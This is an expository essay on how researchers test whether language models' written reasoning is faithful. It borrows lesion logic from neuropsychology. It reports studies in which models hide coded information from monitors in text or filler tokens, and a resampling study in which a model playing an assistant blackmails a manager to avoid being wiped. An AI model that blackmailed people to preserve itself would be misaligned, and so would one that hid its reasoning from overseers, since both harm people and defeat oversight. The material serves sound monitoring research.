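Retraining a base model avoids the distraction, because the model learns the new style before anyone tests it, but the test is then about a different model. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the base model might fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples. Both copies would then do equally well even if the original model had used a code. Roger's result shows only that plainly worded reasoning is *sufficient* for this accuracy, and the original model might still have used a code it didn't need.

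### How much could the wording contribute?

Roger's finding is a null result, so its value depends on how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Roger offered a rough bound. Let E be the accuracy that encoded information contributes and f the share of that information that rewording destroys. Then:

Gap between the two copies = f × E

E = gap ÷ f

After looking at the reworded chains, Roger said it would be very surprising if the rewording had broken less than about a fifth of the links between wording and later reasoning. If that fraction, f, is at least 0.2, E is at most five times the gap, or about 7 points, which is small next to the 50 points or more that reasoning contributes. Roger says a gap of 5 points in a future model would be very concerning. The bound on E would then be 25 points, up to half the benefit of reasoning.

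The 7-point bound is uncertain, partly because it depends on an accuracy gap that Roger measured on 1,500 samples. If we assume both copies were right about 80% of the time, chance alone could shift the gap by nearly 3 points in either direction. A true gap of 4.3 points would raise the bound to about 21 points. Using the same problems for both copies should narrow this range somewhat.

The formula also assumes that destroying a fifth of the code removes a fifth of its benefit. A code with built-in repetition would lose less. Suppose the model writes each hidden bit in three places and reads the bit by majority, and that rewording flips each copy with a probability of 20%. The majority is then wrong only 10.4% of the time, so E could be almost ten times the gap, or about 13 points. Roger acknowledges the related possibility that a small part of the visible reasoning might account for most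 of its benefit.

### Did the rewording destroy the code?

The bound depends most on the claim that rewording destroys at least a fifth of any code. But a consistent paraphraser may translate a code without destroying it. For example, a model might always write an equation after a numbered list but not after a bulleted one. If the paraphraser turns every numbered list into bullets and every bulleted list into a plain paragraph, the link survives in a new form, and the base model can learn it.

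Roger replied that the paraphraser was instructed to standardise the text and that its wording was partly random. If it always uses bullets, or uses them in a random half of cases, the type of list no longer predicts anything. Roger agreed that it is unclear how close real paraphrases come to this.

Anwar and colleagues tested this with codes they had planted themselves. They trained a Qwen3 model to summarise loan applications so that some feature of the summary revealed whether the applicant was English or Welsh. They also trained it to use the summaries to accept every English applicant and reject every Welsh one. Before any rewording, its decisions were 100% accurate for every code. They then had the original model, without this training, reword the summaries, using either a prompt adapted from Roger's or a more aggressive one with instructions to disrupt every possible hidden channel.

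| What carried the code | Accuracy after Roger-style rewording | Accuracy after aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

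If 100% means a code is intact and 50% means the model is guessing, the Roger-style prompt destroyed all of the active/passive code, about a third of the employment/job code and 8% of the list code. It left the other three untouched. Roger's premise that rewording destroys at least a fifth of a code would therefore hold for only two of the six.

This weakens the bound considerably but doesn't refute it. The text was loan summaries rather than maths, the paraphraser was a different model, and the planted codes were simple and clear-cut. Anwar and colleagues accept that codes arising naturally in training may be noisier and easier to break.

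The 38% in the third row is odd because it is worse than guessing. The aggressive rewording may have partly reversed the code, which would be a mild case of translation. If so, someone who knew this could swap the decisions and be right 62% of the time.

Aggressive rewording also damages the content. A model compared the paraphrases with the originals and rated 16% as degraded under the aggressive prompt, against 3% under the Roger-style prompt. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. So accuracy might fall after aggressive rewording because the rewording removed a code, or just because it damaged the facts.

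A paraphrase that keeps the summary's meaning cannot remove the last two codes in the table, because they lie in what the summary claims. The approach a model tries first on a maths problem could carry information in the same way. Roger is more worried about codes of this kind than about codes in wording, but guesses that current models use both equally little. The experiment provides no evidence for that guess.

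Another concern is that a Claude model rewording another Claude model's reasoning might recognise and preserve a code they share. Roger would be very surprised if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done so. But Anwar and colleagues found that models based on GPT-4.1 extracted more information from a cipher used by a retrained GPT-4.1 than models based on GPT-5 did. They suggest that related models may share tendencies that help with decoding, though GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference. Roger's experiment is worth repeating with a paraphraser from another developer.

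### When no deficit appears

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when a patient has damage to some region and still reads normally. This doesn't show that the region plays no part in reading. The damage may have missed the area that matters, the reading test may have been too easy, or the patient may now read in some other way. The same doubt applied to the chip transistors whose removal didn't stop any game from starting.

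The absence of a deficit is evidence that a brain region doesn't matter only to the extent that a deficit would have appeared if it did. A brain scan can at least show how far the damage extends, and a harder reading test can pick up smaller problems. The best equivalent for the paraphrase test is to try it on a model known to use a code. If rewording doesn't lower that model's accuracy, the same result in Claude is very weak evidence that Claude isn't using one. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this kind of check on models trained to use encoded reasoning.

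Anwar and colleagues would rather measure the code's usefulness directly. They give the same text to the suspect model and to a comparison model of similar ability that doesn't know the code:

Steganographic gap = (suspect model's gain in accuracy from the text) − (comparison model's gain)

*Steganography* means hiding information in text that looks ordinary. In the loan experiment, the suspect model was 27 to 52 points ahead for all six codes, including the two that survived every rewording.

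This method also needs controls. Much of the 52-point gap for the heading code arose because the style of the summaries confused the comparison model. When the researchers had that model rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. A gap can also appear just because the comparison model is less capable, so they recommend trying several comparison models.

### Newer models

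Anthropic repeated Roger's experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the result in the model's February 2026 system card. It used 11,000 maths chains from a checkpoint that had been through most of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in which codes seem most likely to develop. The paraphraser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, had a new prompt that made it copy fewer long passages. The two retrained copies performed very similarly on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but it has only 30 problems, so the test could easily miss a gap of a few points.

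In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same finding for Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 chains and an internal maths benchmark. It concluded that most of the information the model uses in its maths reasoning is probably understandable to humans. It added that a model without encoded reasoning may still leave out things an overseer would want to know.

These results show that Roger's finding was not limited to one early checkpoint. However, they were obtained with much the same method, so they share its main weakness. If a Claude model tends to preserve some kind of code when it rewords text, repeating the experiment won't reveal it. Anwar and colleagues also note that Anthropic is the only leading developer to have published tests of this kind, so there is little comparable evidence about other companies' models.

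It is harder to say whether the result extends beyond maths. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic argued that it should, because maths is among the subjects in which encoded reasoning would help most. This is a good argument about codes that save space, but it is less convincing about codes that disguise something, since a model has little reason to hide how it does maths. Anthropic responds that its training doesn't directly reward reasoning for looking a certain way, although it did use transcripts from some earlier models that had such incentives. The report also describes the experiment as replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, which makes the experiment sound more direct than it was.

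The pressure to use even space-saving codes may have been weak in Roger's experiment, because all the chains came from a model with a generous token allowance. Roger thinks the results mostly rule out extensive hidden reasoning under mild pressure to be brief, but would like the test repeated with smaller allowances. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* points out that developers save money when a model reaches the same score with fewer tokens, so today's models are probably already under some pressure to be brief.

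The best independent support for the null results comes from studies of what models can do. Guo et al. (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that leading models could reason accurately in rot13, a well-known cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but struggled with less common ciphers and improved only slowly with extra training. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models readily learned to hide a message in ordinary-looking text and to reason in an obviously strange code. They had much more trouble learning to reason in a code that looked like ordinary text, whether they learned from examples in the prompt, from worked examples in training or by reinforcement learning.

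If this is so hard to learn on purpose, a model seems unlikely to have learned it by accident and to use it for much of its maths. Together with the paraphrase tests, this makes it fairly likely that the Claude models tested up to April 2026 did most of their written maths reasoning in words that mean what they appear to mean. The evidence is much weaker for other subjects and other developers' models, and it is also much weaker against codes that depend on which ideas a model chooses to write down.

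Later models may need new tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. A reader can learn jargon, so it isn't a code, but denser reasoning is harder to paraphrase while being sure the meaning is kept.

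## What if the model makes up for the damage?

If damaging a chain of thought doesn't change the answer, the model may never have used the damaged text, or it may have used the text in the original run and found another way to the answer without it. Neuropsychologists call this second possibility *compensation* when it happens in patients, and it can completely hide a loss from a researcher who only checks whether the patient still gets the right result.

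### How patients compensate

People with pure alexia can write but have great difficulty reading, usually because of damage to the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. *An Eye Movement Study on the Role of the Visual Field Defect* describes how they often can't recognise words they wrote a few minutes earlier. Many compensate by identifying one letter at a time and putting the word together. This takes no new ability, since they still know their letters and how to spell. A test that only counted correctly read words might miss the problem, but timing their reading would reveal it. *Reading therapy strengthens top–down connectivity in patients with pure alexia* notes that, unlike normal readers, these patients take much longer to read long words than short ones, and that clinicians widely treat this as diagnostic.

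Workarounds may also account for much of the apparent recovery of movement after a brain injury. *Recovery after brain injury* points out, for example, that people who have had a stroke often lean with the trunk to reach something. They get hold of the object, but the arm itself may not have improved.

Patients can also relearn a skill. A common explanation is that undamaged tissue takes on the lost function, but Makin and Krakauer (2023) dispute much of the evidence for this in *Against cortical reorganisation*. According to *Remapping and Reconnecting the Language Network after Stroke*, they think practice strengthens circuits that could already do the job before the stroke. If they are right, damage seldom gives the brain new processes, which helps the case for lesion logic. But the previously unused circuits can still mislead a researcher about what the damaged tissue used to do.

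*Degeneracy* means having several structures that can do the same job. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* gives the example of lifting a cup, which you can still do after injuring one hand because you can use the other. Using both hands at once would be redundancy. Similarly, you can read a familiar word aloud by sounding it out or by recognising it whole, and *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* explains that people differ in how much they rely on each method. In one brain-imaging study described in *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience*, people reading aloud showed four patterns of brain activity but read equally well.

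Neuroscientists once considered lesions the gold standard for showing that a brain region is necessary for a function. Degeneracy, the ability of different regions to support the same function, undermined this view, and some concluded that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for any behaviour, according to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*.

A model with fixed weights can't relearn anything between runs, but it can have several ways to reach an answer. If someone deletes the multiplication from the TV reasoning, the model might write it out again or do it internally, where a reader can't see it. Which it does may depend on how much was deleted. *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants* describes a computer model of language recovery after stroke in which the tissue around a lesion helped only if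 enough of it survived. Otherwise the opposite hemisphere did most of the compensating. Similarly, a language model may rewrite a single deleted sentence, but if it loses all its reasoning and has to answer at once, it can only work internally.

### A model with two routes

Suppose that a model always uses its written reasoning and gets 95% of questions right. If it couldn't write anything, it would work out the answers internally and get 80% right. Removing the text therefore costs 15 percentage points:

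Cost of removal = accuracy using the text − accuracy of the backup route = 95 − 80 = 15

The formula has no term for how often the model uses its text. The 15 points measure the gap between the two routes, so models that use their text to very different extents can have the same score:

| Model | Uses its text on | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
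| A | Every question | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| B | The hardest 20% of questions | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| C | Every question | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

Model B correctly answers the easier 80% of questions without using its text. It needs its text for the other 20% and gets three quarters of those right. It uses its text a fifth as often as model A, but removing the text lowers both models' accuracy by the same amount. Model C uses its text as often as model A does, but its backup works so well that removing the text barely lowers its accuracy. In the same way, a hospital with a good generator may run almost normally through a power cut even though it was using grid power beforehand.

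Counting unchanged answers doesn't help. Model A settles none of its answers before it begins to write, yet its answers with and without text would match on between 75% and 85% of questions, depending on how often the two routes fail on the same questions. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model had settled at least three quarters of its answers before writing.

This is another reason to be careful with the truncation scores from 2023. On ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues found that the model was about as accurate without written reasoning as with it. Removing the text would therefore have done little harm to its answers, however much the model normally used it.

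### When the model writes the step again

If someone deletes the sentence containing the multiplication and lets the model keep writing, the model may well multiply again in the next sentence and answer D as before. The deletion then seems to have had no effect, even though the answer still depended on the multiplication.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this problem by *resampling*. They kept the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, had the model write everything after that point again 100 times, and compared the results with those from the original sentence. Resampling treats a chain of thought as one of many the model might have written.

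Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that Kyle, a manager, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They sorted the outcomes of the new runs into six categories, ranging from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

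Their basic measure of a sentence's importance compares the outcomes when the model writes the original sentence with the outcomes when it writes something different in that position:

Importance = D(outcomes with a different sentence in that position ‖ outcomes with the original sentence)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 if they are the same. This formula allows the idea to come back later, so Macar and colleagues added a stricter version:

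Importance++ = D(outcomes when nothing similar appears from that position on ‖ outcomes with the original sentence)

Suppose that a model blackmails Kyle in 80% of the runs that contain a certain sentence and does something else in the other 20%. If it writes a different sentence at that point, the blackmail rate falls only to 75%, because the idea usually returns later. The sentence's importance is then about 0.007. In the runs where the idea never returns, the rate is 40%, so the sentence's importance++ is about 0.38.

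To find such runs, they followed the idea through the text. After each resampling, they looked for the new sentence closest in meaning to the old one. If it was similar enough, they resampled from that sentence, repeating this until the idea was gone or they reached a limit. An idea's *resilience* is the number of rounds it survived.

Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival," had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-outcome example, that would be like blackmail falling from 80% to 77% or 78%. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. The basic measure had given all the categories fairly similar scores, so the difference became clear only when the researchers kept the ideas from coming back.

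Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences were mostly rationalisations and did not drive the decision. Their results are good evidence that the blackmail didn't depend on *writing* such sentences, but weaker evidence that it didn't depend on the motive itself. Even with the sentences removed, the model was still instructed to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. It might also have represented the motive internally, which Macar and colleagues accept their methods can't rule out.

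The high score for plans has a different problem. Importance++ uses only runs in which the idea never came back, and a model that has decided against blackmail has no reason to write a blackmail plan, so the missing plan may be partly a result of the decision. This selection would tend to inflate a sentence's score, which makes the low score for self-preservation the safer finding.

### Edits the model would not have written

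A model can also compensate by ignoring or correcting a sentence that someone else inserted. Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and *off-policy* if not. They inserted sentences that might discourage Alex from blackmail or from exposing the affair, such as by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different run. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many possible next sentences and picked those with the intended meaning.

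The off-policy sentences had small, unstable effects on what the model finally did, mostly close to zero. The on-policy ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The researchers also checked whether the model took the inserted sentence into account in the text just after it. The table shows how often the model ignored the insertion, including in a separate experiment with maths problems.

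| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored: blackmail | Ignored: exposing the affair | Ignored: maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Written by the model at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The models ignored on-policy sentences least often in both decision scenarios but most often in maths, where they ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues think maths may differ because a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The maths results are mixed, since on-policy sentences still had the largest average effect on the researchers' scale of 0 to 5.

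The edits in Lanham and colleagues' corruption test are off-policy, because a different model writes the mistakes. The *Thought Branches* results suggest such a test could seriously underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning when it makes decisions. They give less reason to worry about arithmetic, where most of the corruption results come from. They also don't show that being on-policy is the only thing that matters, because a sentence the model has just written may fit the preceding argument better than a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure", and so make a more specific objection.

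### Thinking over dots

Compensation is harder to detect when the model does it without writing anything meaningful. Researchers can look for it by replacing the reasoning with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. These contain no information about the question, but the network still computes at every token and can use the results at later tokens, so a model could work on the question while processing the filler.

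In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone explained why reasoning helped. They replaced each chain of thought with ellipses, up to the number of tokens in the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets of questions and fell slightly on some, so they concluded that extra computation alone was not the explanation. That conclusion was fair for their model, but it no longer holds for all models.

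*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) tested newer models on generated arithmetic and on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The models had to answer immediately after seeing the problem once, the problem followed by filler, or several copies of the problem. The filler was a count to 300 for the competition problems and to 100 for the arithmetic.

| Model and task | No filler | Counting | Problem repeated |
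|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4.1, arithmetic | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 gained about as much from ellipses or dummy Latin text as from counting, so the content of the filler hardly mattered. Greenblatt found measurable gains in models as old as Claude 3 Opus.

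Gemini 3 Pro got much worse at arithmetic when it was given counting as filler, but much better when it was given the problem ten times. It could evidently use the extra tokens, so something about the counting must have interfered. A drop in accuracy with filler therefore doesn't show that a model can't compute silently. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites later work by Greenblatt in which filler nearly doubled the same model's accuracy, from 18% to 34%, on questions that required combining three facts.

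*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 recent models and found similar variety. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplying four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 improved only on multiplication, and GLM-5 did not clearly improve on either. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, because it got 99.8% of the arithmetic and 98.5% of the multiplication right without reasoning or filler. Removing its reasoning on such problems would barely lower its accuracy, as with model C.

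Filler can improve accuracy without hidden work on the question. In one multiplication experiment, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, and it still helped. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention. Some fillers lowered accuracy by changing the format of the answer. Lists of words such as animals and fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

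### Reading the hidden working

Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see what they did with the filler dots. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

They used a *logit lens*, which converts a network's internal state at some point into the words it would predict from there. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number usually appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the models answered wrong, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not, so the models had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

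Finding a number in the network doesn't prove that the network uses it. The researchers therefore ran pairs of questions that had the same number to add but different facts, and copied the stored internal values for the dots from one run into the other, leaving everything else unchanged. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the values came from typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The values stored for the dots clearly influenced the answer, though they usually didn't determine it.

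They also had a language model guess the hidden numbers and words from a list of the strongest signals, without seeing the question. Its best results ranged from 82% to 94%, depending on the task and model. But the researchers chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names. They don't claim the method would find a vaguer idea, such as an intention to deceive, or computation a model had learned to disguise.

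The models can also write the filler themselves. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5, given examples and told not to reason in words, produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. When it counted to 25 as filler, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46%.

An unchanged answer is therefore harder to interpret, because a model may silently do the original calculation while it processes a corrupted sentence. Nobody has shown that models often do this with ordinary reasoning, and Baherwani and colleagues did not test reasoning text as filler. When they tried to train Qwen3-235B to hide its work on one question within its reasoning about another, the model learned other ways to earn the reward.

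Filler also seems to help much less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens, a gain of about 45 points, compared with about 6 from filler. One likely reason is that a model that only reads dots can't write down intermediate results, so a result from the network's last layer can't return to the first.

Filler is a useful control in a truncation test because cutting text removes both its content and the computation the model does while processing it. Suppose a model gets 95% right with its reasoning, 84% with dots of the same length and 80% with nothing. Four of the 15 lost points may then be due to the lost computation, and 11 to the lost content. This split is valid only if the dots don't themselves lower accuracy, so it is worth trying several kinds of filler and also repeating the question.

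In one of the training experiments, Baherwani and colleagues deleted the reasoning about the first question, and accuracy on the second fell from 96.5% to 94.4%. Putting a single random token in the gap fully restored accuracy, so the drop came from leaving the gap empty, not from losing the reasoning.

### Self-repair inside the network

Compensation also complicates experiments that damage the network itself. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with output from a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the right answer. Some of the last layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's score, also reduced it less.

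For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. A layer that normally adds 10 units to the score might therefore seem to add only 3. McGrath and colleagues warn against assuming that a component is unimportant because removing it does little. The model had these backups even though it was trained without *dropout*, a method that randomly switches parts off during training and had been proposed as their cause.

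Later work found self-repair in models of various families and sizes. But in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that it is imperfect, varies greatly between prompts, and sometimes overcorrects. An experimenter therefore can't correct for it by multiplying every measured effect by a fixed amount.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues present a way to look for backups directly and apply it to a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of this preference for "Mary" over "John". The preference measures 2.57 with the model intact, and removing the three heads reduces it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does nearly twice as much damage as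 the sum of their separate effects.

Researchers who test each part of an intact network separately can't distinguish a useless part from a backup that does nothing until it is needed. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the main heads first, then measured how much more each remaining head mattered than before. This method identified the known backups far better than any measure they took from the intact network alone.

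Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that the network really calls up a backup. A deletion gives only one data point, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They varied the strength of a signal gradually in four models that were judging whether statements were true, and fitted a straight line for each later part:

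Contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the part contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. If own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the part contributes −1.5 in the intact model, which works against the right answer. Without the signal, it contributes 0.5. The part follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change looks like compensation for the damage.

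Of the 81 parts Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights of this kind. The same rule fitted seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit. This account resembles the usual explanation of Sprague's cats, in which a second lesion restored orienting by removing an inhibition, and Makin and Krakauer's view that recovery draws on abilities the brain already had. Ahmad and colleagues selected parts linked to words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Whichever account is right, the effect of deleting a part can be much smaller than the part's contribution.

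The two-stage method of Gong and colleagues would also work on text. If a model calculates 7.2% in one sentence and checks it in another, deleting either sentence alone may have no effect. An experimenter who suspects the first calculation can delete it, then also delete each of the other sentences in turn. In a chain of 30 sentences, this takes 29 further tests, while testing every pair would take 435.

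### Designs that leave less room for compensation

The simplest precaution is to use questions that the model can't answer without reasoning in writing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) counts a chain of thought as necessary for an answer only if the model could not have given that answer without one. In practice, the model must give that answer less than 1% of the time when it can't reason in writing. This rules out most multiple-choice questions, since a model guessing among four options will pick each one about a quarter of the time.

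Questions that a model can't answer without written reasoning have to be chosen separately for each model. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that the point at which they needed written reasoning differed from model to model, even on the same task. Checks for whether a model needs written reasoning should also include filler and repeated questions. DeepSeek V3 solved nearly twice as many systems of equations with filler dots as without, so a test with no filler would have wrongly suggested that it needed written reasoning for many of them.

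Even with these checks, the results apply only to questions that are hard for the model, and don't show how it uses its text on easier ones, which it can answer with or without that text. The study of eleven models provides some evidence on this. It gave the models hints that took some working out, and they usually wrote about the hints even when they could have worked them out silently. For every type of hint, each model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. So being able to work something out silently doesn't mean that a model normally does so, although training that penalised what the models wrote might change this.

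If the model can rewrite an idea that the experimenter removed from its chain of thought, the experimenter should keep removing it until it no longer reappears, as Macar and colleagues did. One chain may need thousands of new runs, so they recommend this method for research and not for monitoring models in use.

The backup route also needs its own measurement, which the question-only control provides. This control is most useful when its results are examined question by question. If the model gets a question right without any text, corrupting the reasoning can reveal whether the model was using it, but removing the reasoning can't. Suppose someone inserts a mistake into every chain written by the invented models A and B, and neither model corrects it. Model A uses its text on every question, so nearly all its answers should change. Model B should change its answers on no more than 20% of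 questions. Corrupting the text therefore separates the two models clearly, whereas removing it lowered both scores by 15 points.

This depends on the models not detecting the mistake. If model A detects it and switches to its backup, it will still get about 80% right and may look much like model B. Models are less likely to detect the edit if the mistake is on-policy. It also helps to record more than the final answer, just as timing reveals the workaround in pure alexia. A model that redoes a deleted step in writing will usually write more, and one that falls back on a weaker internal route may assign the same answer a lower probability.

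## What would a double dissociation prove?

A model that recovers from a mistake in its reasoning may point out the mistake or silently continue with the right figure. In 2024, Yee and colleagues concluded that two distinct mechanisms produce these two kinds of recovery. They borrowed their method from neuropsychology, where its strongest version is the *double dissociation*, in which two kinds of damage have opposite effects on two tasks. Many neuropsychologists regard a double dissociation as the best evidence for separate systems in the mind, but they disagree about how much it proves.

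### Why one patient is not enough

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955 while considering damage to the temporal lobes, which makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, that doesn't prove that the temporal lobes serve vision and not touch. They might serve both, and vision might be easier to disrupt.

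Teuber therefore wanted a second patient with the opposite problem:

- Patient A performs normally on task I (touch) but poorly on task II (vision).
- Patient B, with damage in a different place, performs normally on task II but poorly on task I.

If vision were just the more fragile ability, patient B should have lost it before touch. Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof" that a function was specific to one area. Davies recounts that the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that this conclusion doesn't follow logically, though he still thought the argument valuable. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the requirement that the damage be in different places, because they wanted to find the components of the mind, not their locations.

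### Two patients with opposite memory problems

After the operation on his hippocampus, H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but his short-term memory was intact. He could repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. This fitted the leading theory of memory in the 1960s, in which information reached long-term memory only by passing through short-term memory. H.M. had apparently lost something else that long-term memory needed.

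K.F. had the opposite problem after a severe head injury that damaged his left parietal lobe. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words as well as a healthy person. If information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, his long-term memory should have suffered too. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice later recalled that when his colleague Elizabeth Warrington first described the case, he told her it was "theoretically impossible".

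K.F.'s case shifted support towards theories with a second route into long-term memory. It contradicted the old theory by itself, since H.M.'s case was compatible with both. But H.M.'s case helps to rule out a simpler explanation of K.F.'s, that learning word pairs is just easier than repeating digits, because H.M. found learning the pairs much harder.

### Resource artefacts

Two opposite deficits can still come from damage to a single system. Shallice began with a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this deficit doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for them. He called such a difference a *resource artefact*, which arises when two tasks use the same system but performance on them declines differently as damage reduces what that system can do.

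Suppose that task I holds up well under modest damage and then collapses, while task II declines steadily. Two patients with different amounts of damage to the same system might score as follows:

| | Capacity lost | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30% | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B | 80% | 5% | 20% |

Patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does the reverse, so comparing the tasks within each patient suggests a double dissociation. But patient A does better than patient B on both tasks, as one would expect of someone with less damage.

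Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients on each task, looking for a pair in which patient A does better than patient B on task I but worse on task II. Damage to a single system with one resource can't produce this pattern if having more of the resource never makes performance worse, because the patient with more of it left must do at least as well on both tasks. H.M. and K.F. show the pattern, since H.M. was better at repeating digits and K.F. was better at learning new material.

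Requiring each patient's better score to be normal, as Teuber did, doesn't quite solve the problem. Patient B might score just inside the normal range on task II and patient A just outside it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same mistake is easy to make with a chain of thought. Suppose cutting a quarter of the reasoning lowers accuracy more on logic puzzles than on arithmetic, and cutting three quarters lowers it more on arithmetic. The two cuts may differ only in how much damage they do, even though the pattern looks like a double dissociation. If the larger cut lowers accuracy more on both kinds of question, the results give no reason to think the model reasons about them in separate ways.

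### Opposite deficits without separate systems

Shallice's comparison rules out a single damaged system with one resource, but many other arrangements can produce the same result. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. People digest both foods with the same system, apart from some small chemical differences, but someone who knew nothing about digestion might conclude from these two cases that the systems are separate. The double dissociation is real, but however extreme it is, it shows only that the two processes differ somewhere.

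In Chater's other main example, the two tasks normally use the same parts of the body, and the double dissociation comes entirely from the backup strategies. A person stands up and uses their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If they injure that hand, they can pick fruit with the left one but can't write, whereas if they injure their legs, they can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit.

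Compensation could also produce a double dissociation in a language model. A model might use both the figures and the names in its reasoning to answer two kinds of question, where the first kind repeats the figures in the question itself and the second repeats the names. Deleting the figures from the reasoning would then harm only the answers to the second kind, because the model could still read the figures in the first. Deleting the names would harm only the answers to the first kind. An experimenter might infer that the model relies on names for the first kind and figures for the second, even though it had used both to answer each kind.

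*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) used an artificial neural network to try to explain a double dissociation between two real patients with reading problems. According to Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, C.A.V. read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. These scores pass Shallice's test, and a natural explanation is that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

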